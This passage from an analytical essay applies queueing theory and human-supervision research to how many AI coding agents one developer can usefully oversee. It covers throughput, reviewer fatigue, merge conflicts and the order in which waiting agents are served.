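A single such episode adds little waiting. With 1-minute handlings, the ten agents wait another 4½ minutes on average once the operator is back. The first ones return with new requests while the last are still waiting, so with exponential times the operator is next idle after about 21 minutes. After that the queue behaves as usual. Gunther (2008) points out in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* that queueing destroys the synchrony, as it did for the ten agents that all stopped at 9:00.

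For the agents to stop together in every round, something has to hold them back. Holtman and Gunther describe a repairman who puts each repaired part in an output bin and returns the parts to operation only when all of them are done. A developer does the same by reviewing ten changes, merging them all and only then handing out the next ten tasks. If every run takes Z minutes, a round lasts Z for the runs and NS for the handling, and throughput is

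X = N / (Z + NS).

This is the lower limit from the earlier worst case. For ten agents, it gives 10 requests every 19 minutes, or 31.6 an hour, which is 5.3 times the 6 an hour for a single agent.

Gunther shows that this gain follows Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much faster a program runs on several processors. Part of the program, a share σ of its running time on one processor, can't be divided up. With N processors the program runs

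N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

times as fast. To get the same expression for agents, divide N / (Z + NS) by the throughput of one agent, 1 / (Z + S), and set σ = S/(S + Z). The undivided share is the operator's part of a round, here 1 minute in 10. However many processors there are, the gain in Amdahl's law stays below 1/σ, which equals 1 + Z/S, the saturation point. For the developer with the ten tasks, the gain from more agents can approach 10 but never reach it.

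If the agents stop independently, a developer needs far fewer of them to approach the same ceiling. Ten independent agents achieve a gain of 8.3, which would take 45 synchronized agents. Holtman and Gunther compared the two arrangements in simulations with up to 100 jobs, each of which needed a shared server for a tenth of its working time. With 100 jobs, the server handled 30,118 requests in 3,000 seconds when the jobs were independent and 27,624 when they were synchronized. The difference is small because 100 jobs are so far beyond the saturation point of 10 that even synchronized jobs kept the server busy 92 per cent of the time.

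The synchronized simulation paused all running jobs whenever one was with the server, and it used no output bin. An operator does something similar by halting every agent to look at a problem in their shared files. Between pauses, N agents produce a request every Z/N minutes on average, and handling it takes another S minutes while they are all stopped. There is therefore one request every Z/N + S minutes, which is again a throughput of N / (Z + NS).

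The output bin gives this throughput only if all runs take equally long. If run times are exponential with the same 9-minute mean, the slowest of ten agents takes 26.4 minutes on average. A developer who waits for all ten to finish before reviewing any work, and then releases them together, averages 36.4 minutes per round.

| Ten agents, 9-minute runs, 1-minute handlings | Requests per hour | Gain over one agent |
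|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular, released one at a time | 60 | 10 |
| Exponential and independent, released one at a time | 49.9 | 8.3 |
| Equal runs, all released together | 31.6 | 5.3 |
| Exponential runs, operator waits for the last, all released together | 16.5 | 2.7 |

The last figure is below the supposed worst case because that case assumes that agents wait only for the operator. Here they also wait for one another, and the operator sits idle while finished work piles up. By dealing with each agent when it stops and restarting it straight away, a developer in this position could triple the number of requests handled without speeding up any agent or review.

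## How does a person differ from the server in the textbook?

Unlike the operator in the calculations so far, a person can fail to notice that an agent has stopped, and sometimes leaves the desk for meetings. People also get tired, so their speed can depend on how busy the past hour was. Most of the evidence on how much these differences matter comes from people supervising simulated drones and aircraft.

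### Requests that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divided the time a drone needs its operator into three parts. In *queue* time the operator is busy with another drone, and in *interaction* time the operator is working on this one. They attributed the rest to lost *situation awareness*, when the operator is free but doesn't realise that the drone needs anything. A textbook server doesn't have this third kind of delay, because it starts work whenever someone is in line.

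Their twelve participants, nine of them with flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences within set time windows. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator had to change the plan when targets or threats changed, and with most displays also had to give the commands to arm and fire. After about an hour and a half to two hours of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13. Each of four displays, with rising levels of automation, had three users:

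- **Manual:** a table of times and targets.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

| Part of the delay | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
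|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Interaction | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Unnoticed | 263.7 | 239.7 |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. For example, people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area.

With three people per display and standard deviations this large, the exact figures don't mean much, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few participants. Their method may also have overstated unnoticed time. They worked from mouse clicks and time stamps, and counted a delay as unnoticed if a drone needed attention while the operator appeared to be doing nothing. An operator who was studying the map and thinking could be recorded the same way as one who had missed the problem.

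More help from the software did not always reduce the delay. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005) reports that the active display produced the worst performance of the four. Its users spent so long trying to smooth out the predicted busy periods that they lost track of the current situation. The superactive display did best on several measures, but its users let the drones destroy more friendly targets by mistake. An agent that proceeds unless the operator objects in time carries the same risk.

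### The revised fan-out formula

Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, WT, to the fan-out formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the queue time plus the unnoticed time. With the data from the busier sessions, this lowered the predicted number of drones by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. The smallest drop was with the superactive one. They describe the result as an upper limit and not as a prediction of how many drones a person can control.

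The formula is not an upper limit for coding agents either. If the times are averages per request, then IT + WT is R in the earlier notation, the whole time a request keeps an agent blocked, so the formula is (Z + R)/R. By Little's law, that equals N divided by the average number of blocked agents. For someone with four drones, a result below four therefore means that, on average, more than one drone needed attention at a time. That matters more for drones over hostile territory than for stopped coding agents.

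If ten agents have exponentially distributed run and handling times averaging 9 minutes and 1 minute, the average wait is 2.0 minutes, and the revised formula gives 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 agents. Yet the operator handles 49.9 requests an hour with ten agents and would handle only 23 with four. Even if the aim is to have no more than one agent blocked on average, four is too few, because cutting the number of agents also shortens the queue and six would meet that aim. This helps explain why Crandall and Cummings got predictions that were too low when they corrected the formula for waiting.

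In a closed queue, a stopped agent is idle until the operator notices it, but it takes none of the operator's time, so it affects the operator's workload as if it were still running. If the operator takes 2 minutes on average to notice each stop, even while busy with another agent, the queue behaves as if runs lasted 11 minutes instead of 9.

| Agents | Time to notice a stop (min) | Requests per hour | Idle time per request (min) | Revised fan-out |
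|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 44.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 50.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Two more agents make up for the slow noticing, although the revised formula suggests having fewer. This works only if the delay stays at 2 minutes, which it probably wouldn't. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran a simulation with 74 participants and found that the busier the operator, the longer vehicles waited because of inattention. Adding that relation to a computer model of the queue improved its predictions.

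Watching for problems is itself a task. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles without intervening, so that the length of interventions could not affect the result. According to Coventry University, five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the person.

A coding agent that stops for permission can notify the operator, whereas a drone circling over a target may give no signal. Notifications, or a dashboard that shows which agents are blocked, should make the unnoticed share much smaller than the two thirds in the drone experiment. Neither helps the operator notice an agent that keeps working on the wrong thing.

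### An hour's meeting

Queueing theorists call any absence of the server a *vacation*, whatever the reason. A short vacation has little effect. During a long one, every agent eventually reaches a point where it needs the operator, and all work then stops until the operator returns.

Suppose the operator with ten agents goes to a one-hour meeting. When it starts, an average of 7.5 agents are running and 2.5 are blocked. The running agents work for another 9 minutes on average before they block too. Together they do about 67 minutes of work during the meeting, compared with about 450 in a normal hour. There is a 99 per cent chance that all ten are blocked by the end.

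The operator can make up almost none of the lost hour. They would normally have handled 50 requests in that time, but only ten are waiting afterwards, because blocked agents send no more. Working without a break for a while after returning recovers about two of the 50. In an open queue, all 50 would still be waiting and none would be lost, though at the same workload the operator would need about five hours to clear them.

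The next table follows an eight-hour day, with the same run times and handling times throughout.

| Agents | Operator's absences | Operator busy over the day | Requests handled | Average wait (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 83% | 399 | 2.0 |
| 10 | one of 60 minutes | 73% | 352 | 3.7 |
| 10 | twelve of 5 minutes, evenly spread | 76% | 364 | 3.2 |
| 8 | none | 71% | 341 | 1.3 |

The meeting doesn't show up in average utilization. An operator who is busy 73 per cent of the day seems to have time for another agent or two, and looks much like an operator who has eight agents and never leaves. The average wait isn't much better. It is 3.7 minutes on the day of the meeting, but ten requests wait nearly an hour and the other 340 or so wait about 2 minutes.

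The meeting would raise the variance of handling times much more than the average. It delays an agent just as a 60-minute request from someone else would. If the developer logged it as one, the day's average handling time would rise from 1 minute to 1.17 minutes, but the squared coefficient of variation would rise from 1 to about 8.

Twelve short absences lose less work than one long one because most agents are still running when the operator comes back. The loss depends on the length of the absence compared with the run time. Ten agents that run for 90 minutes and then need 10 minutes of handling have the same saturation point as before, because it depends only on the ratio of Z to S, and they keep the operator busy for the same share of the time. During an hour's meeting, though, these agents would do 73 per cent of their usual work instead of 15.

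Agents wait longest overnight. If the operator clears the queue at six in the evening and returns at nine the next morning, ten agents with 9-minute runs will work for a total of 1.5 agent-hours out of 150 and spend the rest waiting.

### Where the 70 per cent limit comes from

Cummings and Mitchell also repeat the rule of thumb that operators who are busy more than 70 per cent of the time perform significantly worse, and cite three earlier works for it. Lee, Kolling and Lewis describe two of those works and a later experiment in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (2011).

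The oldest study, a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic control by Schmidt, used simulations to measure how long controllers took over their tasks. The average delay rose rapidly as controllers went from 65 to 75 per cent busy, but it would do the same for a machine that never tires. In an open queue, delay is proportional to U/(1 − U), where U is the fraction of time the server is busy. That quantity rises by 62 per cent over Schmidt's range and rises even faster beyond it. The result is a good reason to leave some slack in an open queue, but it isn't evidence that people get slower or more careless at 70 per cent.

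Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 experiment is better evidence. People redirected cruise missiles in flight, and their performance fell significantly once they were more than 70 per cent busy. According to Lee and colleagues, the same effect appeared in a 2010 study of operators who controlled several drones with the help of planning software. Both studies used simulated military tasks with deadlines, in which an operator who falls behind also misses targets.

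Lee and colleagues then ran their own test with 28 people recruited from a student community. Aircraft appeared on a screen one after another, and participants chose a speed for each to avoid a collision. They worked in periods long enough to bring utilization up to 90 per cent by the end, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds in between. The chance of an error rose linearly, from about 28 per cent when people had been busy for a third of the time since the start of their last break to about 36 per cent when they had been busy for nine tenths of it. The length of the breaks made no significant difference, and errors didn't build up over a session.

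A straight line has no limit at 70 per cent or at any other level of utilization. But this test is hard to compare with the others because people worked without pause between breaks, so higher utilization meant only that they had worked longer since their last break. No trial lasted more than 20 minutes, so the test couldn't detect the effects of a long day.

Utilization may not be a good gauge of strain. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (2023), used data from ten pilots who each supervised twelve simulated delivery drones and had to reroute some of them around closed airspace. They looked for measures that would predict whether a pilot rated the work as more or less demanding than the median. The time until the pilot sent the first new route helped predict all four of the ratings they could model. The total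 time spent rerouting, the measure closest to utilization, was not in the best model for any of them. The best models were right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

An operator with ten agents and the usual 9-minute runs would have to drop to eight agents to stay busy less than about 70 per cent of the time, and would then handle 43 requests an hour instead of 50. That is a modest reduction if the 70 per cent limit is real, but there is little evidence for the limit.

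### Handling time that depends on recent work

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, modeled a queue whose server speeds up and slows down. They took the idea from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which dates from a 1908 experiment on mice. Under this law, performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then gets worse.

Their operator has a state x between 0 and 1 that tracks how busy the recent past has been. It changes according to

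dx/dt = (b − x)/τ,

where b is 1 while the operator is handling a task and 0 otherwise. The state therefore climbs towards 1 during work and sinks towards 0 during rest. The constant τ sets how fast it does so. If τ is 5 minutes, someone who starts from complete rest and works for 5 minutes reaches 0.63.

Handling time is a function of the state at the moment the task begins. In *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* (2011), Savla and Frazzoli use a curve from one of their earlier experiments:

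S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds.

A completely rested operator takes 99 seconds to complete a task, and one at x = 0.58 takes 21. An operator with a long backlog who starts each task as soon as the last one is done will end up taking 61 seconds per task, and would be quicker with pauses. Savla and Frazzoli's rule is to release a new task to the operator only when x has fallen to a certain threshold. With their curve and a τ of 5 minutes, the best threshold is about 0.655.

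| When the operator starts the next task | Handling (s) | Pause (s) | Tasks per hour | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 61 | 0 | 59 | 100% |
| When x falls to 0.655 | 22.4 | 11.1 | 107 | 67% |
| When x falls to 0.583, the fastest state | 21.2 | 14.3 | 102 | 60% |

Savla and Frazzoli prove that if all tasks are alike, no rule can sustain a higher rate than the threshold rule. Any schedule that returns the operator to their starting state can be cut up and rearranged into one-task cycles, each of which also ends in the state it began in. No such cycle can be shorter than the best one, here 33.5 seconds, so no schedule can average less than that per task. The threshold rule repeats the best cycle for as long as there is a backlog.

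In the model, a busy spell can also have lasting effects. If a task arrives every 40 seconds, an operator who starts fresh settles at about 22 seconds per task and is busy 55 per cent of the time. If a rush pushes x above roughly 0.81, the pauses between tasks become too short for recovery. Handling times then rise towards 61 seconds, and the backlog grows even though tasks arrive no faster than before. In a closed queue the backlog can't exceed the number of agents, but with enough agents the operator could stay in the slow state, so adding agents could reduce output.

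The 67 per cent in the table comes entirely from the shape of one curve, and a different curve would give a different figure, so it doesn't support the 70 per cent limit. Savla and Frazzoli call the experimental justification "loose", and in a fuller account, *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012), they describe their evidence from human operators as preliminary. The threshold rule is better supported than the numbers. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) proves that, in a related model, some threshold is still optimal even if speed doesn't rise and then fall with activity.

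Savla and Frazzoli also prove that the operator can sustain a higher rate if tasks vary in size than if all are equal, and they suggest repackaging work to make it as uneven as possible. This result is harder to accept because of how the model treats long tasks. In their most extreme example, nearly all tasks are tiny and one in 200 is huge, taking about 70 minutes at the operator's best speed. The model fixes the speed at the start of each task, so the operator works equally fast for all 70 minutes. The state also can't rise above 1, so a long task needs hardly more rest afterwards than a medium one. The result therefore isn't a good reason for a developer to combine ten reviews into one.

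### Speed, care and reading code

Handling time can also fall because the operator takes less care. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) treats the time given to each task as a choice. The expected reward from spending t seconds on a task is

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − t)),

which is close to zero for the first few seconds, rises steeply around 5 and then levels off. With ten tasks and 30 seconds, the best policy is to drop six and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. If the reward is the chance of a correct decision, this gives 3.7 correct decisions on average. Dividing the time equally gives 1.2, because 3 seconds is too short to decide anything properly.

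A reviewer with ten waiting agents faces much the same choice, except that "dropping" a review should mean leaving the agent blocked. If the reviewer skims all ten instead, S falls and the number of requests handled rises, which would be an improvement by every formula so far.

Seeing the queue also affects how fast people work. In the experiments in *Humans Are Not Machines*, people served a queue more slowly when they couldn't easily see its length. A developer who sees a list of waiting agents may therefore speed up, which is more welcome for routine approvals than for a change to the payment system.

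None of the drone and air traffic experiments had people read code, and the difference in time scale alone makes their numbers hard to transfer. Lee and colleagues' participants needed about 16 seconds to deal with five aircraft, and Savla and Frazzoli's curve covers tasks of 20 to 100 seconds. Approving a command takes a comparable time, but a review can take ten minutes or more. If the threshold rule with its 5-minute τ applied to a ten-minute review, it would prescribe less than two minutes of rest afterwards, and a lunch break would erase the effect of the morning's work. The model leaves out whatever makes someone a worse reviewer at five in the afternoon than at ten in the morning. It also counts meetings as rest, so it would treat someone leaving a demanding hour-long meeting as fully rested, and therefore slow.

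A collision on the screen immediately shows that the operator chose the wrong speed, but a bug that a tired reviewer misses may not surface for weeks. A developer can measure run times, handling times and absences from a log of when agents stopped and resumed. To find out whether reviews get worse under load, they would also have to record how busy they were at each review and later check which approved changes were faulty.

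## When does one more agent add nothing, or reduce output?

An extra agent usually raises output, but by less than the agent before it did. The queue alone is enough to cause these shrinking gains. Depending on prices, the gain may be worth less than the agent costs. Total output can fall if the operator also gets slower with every agent to keep track of, but how much the operator slows can't be determined from Z and S.

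### How fast the gains shrink

Suppose again that agents run for an average of 9 minutes and then need an average of 1 minute of handling, with both times exponentially distributed. The gain from adding one more agent can then be found by comparing utilization with and without it.

| Agent added | Utilization gained (percentage points) | Extra requests per hour | Average wait afterwards (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
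| 1st | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5th | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 10th | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 11th | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 13th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 15th | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 16th | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 20th | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10.0 |

Adding an agent still increases output at the saturation point of ten agents, because the operator still has idle time there. Well beyond that point, each new agent adds little output and lengthens the average wait by nearly one handling time.

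A developer would not see this in the sixteenth agent's own log. That agent sends 3.7 requests an hour, which looks useful, but the other fifteen together now send 3.2 fewer than before. A developer who judges each agent by its own output, rather than by the total, will therefore keep too many.

### When an agent is worth its cost

Let v be the value of one handled request and c the cost of keeping one more agent for a minute. If X(N) is the throughput with N agents, the Nth agent is worth having if

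v × [X(N) − X(N − 1)] > c.

Suppose each minute of an agent's time costs 1 per cent of the value of handling one request. Another agent is then worth adding if it raises output by more than 0.01 requests a minute. The fifteenth agent adds 0.0139 and the sixteenth adds 0.0088, so the best number is 15. At a cost of 5 per cent it would be 10, and at 0.1 per cent it would be 19, so a fiftyfold difference in cost less than doubles the number. If all times were perfectly regular, the best number would be 10 at any cost below 10 per cent, because the eleventh agent would add nothing.

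The cost c includes only charges that apply whether an agent is running or blocked, such as a reserved machine or a subscription. Each request takes an average of 9 minutes of running time however many agents there are, so charges for running time add the same average amount per request. They can make the whole activity unprofitable, but they don't make the sixteenth agent less worthwhile than the first.

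Waiting may itself cause a loss. Adding the Nth agent raises the average number of agents waiting by 1 − (Z + S) × [X(N) − X(N − 1)], which is what remains after counting the increases in those running and in handling. If each minute an agent waits also loses 1 per cent of the value of one handling, the best number of agents falls from 15 to 14. At 5 per cent, it falls to 11.

### Code that goes stale

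For example, other changes may reach the shared code while a finished change waits for review. The two may then conflict, and someone has to reconcile them. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) that AI agents had written and nobody had merged. Of these, 27.67 per cent conflicted with the code they were meant to join. The rate may be different for accepted work, because the sample excludes merged pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge also didn't relate conflicts to waiting time, so their results can't show how quickly the risk of conflict grows while a change waits.

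Waiting changes can also conflict with one another. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tried to merge pairs of agent-written pull requests that had been open at the same time, one pair per repository. They found conflicts in 19.8 per cent of 601 pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 per cent of 115 pairs from different products. In roughly 42 per cent of the conflicts they classified, either one change kept a file that the other removed, or both changes created their own version of the same file.

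The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Five waiting changes form 10 pairs and ten form 45. If 19.8 per cent of pairs conflict, five changes produce about 2 conflicts on average and ten produce about 9. These figures are probably too high for a developer who divides up the work sensibly. Some of the sampled pairs may have been rival attempts at the same task, and agents working in separate repositories can't produce this kind of conflict. But Xu and colleagues counted only overlapping text, so they missed changes that merge cleanly and then break the program.

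Agents can do some of the repairs. In a Q&A published by Anthropic, one speaker describes an automatic loop that updates his waiting pull requests to match the current code and fixes their failed tests. Conflicts then take mostly agent time. If the operator has to resolve them, each added agent can make all the other agents' work take longer to handle.

### When handling slows down

Suppose handling takes 1 minute with a single agent and each further agent adds 5 per cent of that, because the operator has more to remember and reconcile. With N agents, the handling time is

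S(N) = 1 + 0.05(N − 1) minutes.

The formulas for the closed queue still work, with this new value of S for each N.

| Agents | Handling time (min) | Requests per hour | Requests per hour if handling stayed at 1 min | Average wait (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 39.3 | 49.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 1.55 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 1.70 | 35.3 | 58.8 | 14.8 |
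| 20 | 1.95 | 30.8 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

Throughput peaks at about 0.66 requests a minute with ten agents and drops to 0.51 with twenty. With twenty agents, the operator is busy almost all the time but handles fewer requests than with eight.

The peak depends on the assumed 5 per cent growth. At 2 per cent, throughput is highest with 13 agents, at 47.5 requests an hour. At 10 per cent, it is highest with 8 agents, at 32.3 an hour. Because throughput is nearly flat around its peak, even a small cost per agent makes it sensible to use fewer agents. With 5 per cent growth, if an agent-minute costs 1 per cent of the value of one handling, the best number is 9 instead of 15.

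### The universal scalability law

Computer engineers have a general formula for systems whose output rises, levels off and then falls. It is called the universal scalability law, and it gives the gain over a single processor, or here a single agent, as

C(N) = N / [1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)].

The term with σ stands for time spent queueing for something shared. Without the κ term, the formula is Amdahl's law, which earlier described agents that all stop at once. The κ term grows roughly with the square of N, like the number of pairs. In computers it represents the work of keeping copies of data consistent, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The gain peaks at

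N = √[(1 − σ)/κ].

Gunther proves that this law also describes a repairman whose machines all stop together and who takes longer per repair the more machines there are. If each extra agent lengthens handling time by a fraction c of its original value S, a round lasts Z + NS[1 + c(N − 1)] minutes. Dividing N by this duration gives the throughput, and dividing that by the throughput of a single agent gives the formula above, with σ = S/(S + Z) and κ = cσ.

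In the example with 5 per cent growth, σ is 0.1 and κ is 0.005. The law predicts a peak at about 13 agents, with a gain of 4.4. If the agents stop independently, the peak comes at 10, with a gain of 6.6. The law's curve has the right shape for independent agents, but a developer who calculates σ and κ from S, Z and c will get the wrong peak.

Engineers can also estimate σ and κ from data. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) uses steady measurements of throughput at each level of load.

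In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a developer who posts as mempko estimated in 2026 that eight agents would yield less code than four. Writing by hand, mempko measured about 14,000 lines of code a month, compared with about 70,000 when working with four agents, each in its own repository. From commits and agent history, mempko calculated σ as 12 per cent, but "set" κ at 3.2 per cent to represent the overhead of switching between agents. With these values, the law gives a gain of 2.29 for four agents and 2.20 for eight, which would reduce the 70,000 lines to about 67,000.

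Nobody ran eight agents, and the predicted loss is only 4 per cent. The loss disappears if κ is below 2.75 per cent. If κ were half of mempko's value, eight agents would produce about 79,000 lines, and if it were zero, about 103,000. The measurements can't distinguish between these cases because they were all made with four agents.

If the estimate is interpreted as a queue, it also implies that the operator slows down considerably as agents are added. Dividing κ by σ gives c = 0.27, so each extra agent would lengthen every handling by 27 per cent of its original time. A review that takes ten minutes with one agent would take 29 with eight. With that much slowing, eight agents would send about 8 per cent fewer requests than four, even if they stopped independently. Someone moving between unrelated codebases might slow down this much, but the post contains no measurement of it.

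### Is the operator's judgement a fixed ceiling?

Even without any slowdown, the operator's time limits output. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) compares the operator to a lock that only one thread of a program can hold at a time. Agents can write code in parallel, but each needs the same person's judgement before its work can be merged. Osmani calls this the serial fraction in Amdahl's law and advises developers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), he reports that three well-reviewed agent threads give him more usable output than six half-supervised ones.

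Osmani also warns that extra agents make the queue longer, which is mainly a problem in open queues. *The Final Bottleneck* describes how the open-source project Pi limits its queue by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust.

As long as the tasks stay the same, adding agents cannot raise the maximum of 1/(kS) tasks a minute. But this maximum limits the number of tasks, regardless of their size.

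The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar objection to Amdahl's law. As Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* recounts, he observed that people use a larger computer to solve larger problems, not just to solve the old ones faster. In Gustafson's version, the gain is σ + (1 − σ)N. With σ = 0.1 and N = 20, this is 18.1, compared with 6.9 under Amdahl's law. The post predicts that developers will likewise take on more work, but only until coordinating the agents becomes the bottleneck.

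Gunther shows that Gustafson's law holds in the queue only if run time grows in proportion to N while handling time stays the same. With twenty agents, a run that used to take 9 minutes would have to last three hours, and each handling would still have to take one minute. This is plausible if tests can determine whether the work is right, but much less so if someone has to read it.

The dispute therefore depends on how the operator's time per task changes as tasks get larger. The next table doubles the size of tasks that originally need six one-minute handlings each. At the original size, the ceiling is 10 tasks an hour.

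| Operator's time for the double-sized task | Most double-sized tasks per hour | Equivalent in original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, the same as before | 10 | 20 |
| 8.5 minutes | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 12 minutes, twice as long | 5 | 10 |

Gustafson's reply assumes the first row. If the last row is right, larger tasks don't raise the ceiling at all.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues for the last row. His model treats a task as a series of decisions. A fixed share of them are new to the agent, so a person has to settle them. Checking and correcting the output also takes time in proportion to its size, so human effort doubles when the task doubles in size. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows directly from his assumptions and lists ways it could fail: one high-level instruction may settle many small decisions, software may check the output, or the agent may learn during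 the task and need less help towards the end.

In Liang's model, a better agent can still increase the amount of work one operator can direct. In his simulations, making the agent more accurate and able to correct itself cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, with the same share of new decisions, so the operator could direct 2.3 times as much work. The amount of work can therefore keep increasing even if the operator still makes judgements one at a time.

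Some common remedies are harder to assess because they shift the operator's work. Martinelli (2026), in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, recommends making most decisions before an agent starts. The agent then stops less often, but writing a detailed specification also counts as handling. The ceiling therefore rises only if the operator's total time per task falls. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, put one agent in charge of the others on each project so he no longer had to carry information between them. His agents then made more commits (recorded code changes) to one of his apps in two weeks than he had in five years, but he still calls himself the bottleneck.

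### Evidence on the ceiling

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents combined, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but made only 1.3 times as many releases. If these averages can be divided, the units of work also grew, to about seven times as many lines per pull request.

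Much less of the gain reached users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to stages of human work that AI can't easily replace, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. At 0.25, if both inputs have equal weight, unlimited code with unchanged human effort would raise a stage's output by only 26 per cent. Larger releases could hide some of the benefit, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four app marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. That may also be because users have limited time for new apps.

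Reviews seem to take longer when changes are larger. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, report that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30 per cent, pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines, and reviews took longer. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which 45 per cent of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

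However, merge conflicts are a reason to prefer larger tasks. Ogenrwot and Businge found a conflict rate of about 10 per cent for changes of 2 lines, nearly 30 per cent for 25 lines and 32 to 33 per cent for 46 to 185 lines. Splitting a 100-line change into four 25-line changes would produce four changes that each conflict almost as often as the original.

The number of finished items per person has also risen at Salesforce, which reports that its developers completed 90.5 per cent more work items in July 2026 than a year earlier. If they were already finishing as many items as they could, the human time per item must have fallen by almost half, or the items must have become smaller. If they had spare capacity, the extra work may have used it up.

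Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September, and that it now considers its infrastructure the bottleneck. The September figure appears to be close to a peak, since the chart described in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) shows about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and 30,401 on the 9th. Giving each of 30,000 changes one minute of human attention would take 500 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 63 people. Ten-minute reviews would take 625 people. The growth is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of careful reading per change, but we can't tell how far the human time per change has fallen without knowing how many people review code and for how long.

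Agents can take over some of the reviewing. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani says that people read no faster than before, but that he now has agents sort incoming pull requests. This lowers his time per task, though he still thinks a person must be confident in the result.

Duthu (2026) reports in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* that he limited himself to two agents in March 2026. By June he sometimes ran a dozen, because they needed him less often and he could see on a new screen which one was waiting. He closed about thirty small issues in three weeks. But his colleagues had to review the changes, and he admits that he reduced his own work per change partly by making their reviews more work. If he spends 2 minutes on a task and a colleague spends 10 minutes reviewing it, he could start thirty tasks an hour, but the colleague can approve only six.

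## Which waiting agent should the operator serve first?

Suppose two agents are blocked. One needs a 1-minute approval from the operator, and the other needs a 15-minute review. Both orders take the operator 16 minutes, but doing the approval first delays the review by 1 minute, while doing the review first delays the approval by 15.

### Smith's rule

A minute of delay may cost more for one agent than for another. Let c be the cost of each minute that an agent stays blocked, and take two agents, i and j, that are next to each other in line. Swapping them changes nothing for the rest of the line, because together they take the operator just as long. If i goes first, j waits an extra S_i minutes, at a cost of c_j × S_i. If j goes first, the extra cost is c_i × S_j. So i should go first if c_j × S_i is the smaller of the two, which means

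c_i / S_i > c_j / S_j.

Wherever an order breaks this condition, a swap lowers the total delay cost. The best order therefore starts with the agent that has the highest delay cost per minute of handling. This is Smith's rule, from 1956. Queueing theorists call it the *c-mu rule*, where μ is the handling rate 1/S. If delay costs the same for every agent, the rule is to serve the shortest task first. The 15-minute review should go before the approval only if delaying the review costs more than 15 times as much per minute as delaying the approval, perhaps because a release depends on it.

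The swap argument assumes that handling times don't depend on the order of service. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studies farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops, where a supervisor has to walk to each one. Each rescue changes the supervisor's distance to the other robots, so choosing the best robot one at a time can be far from optimal for the fleet. A developer has a milder version of this problem if reviewing two changes to the same codebase in a row is quicker than reviewing them an hour apart.

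### Agents that come back

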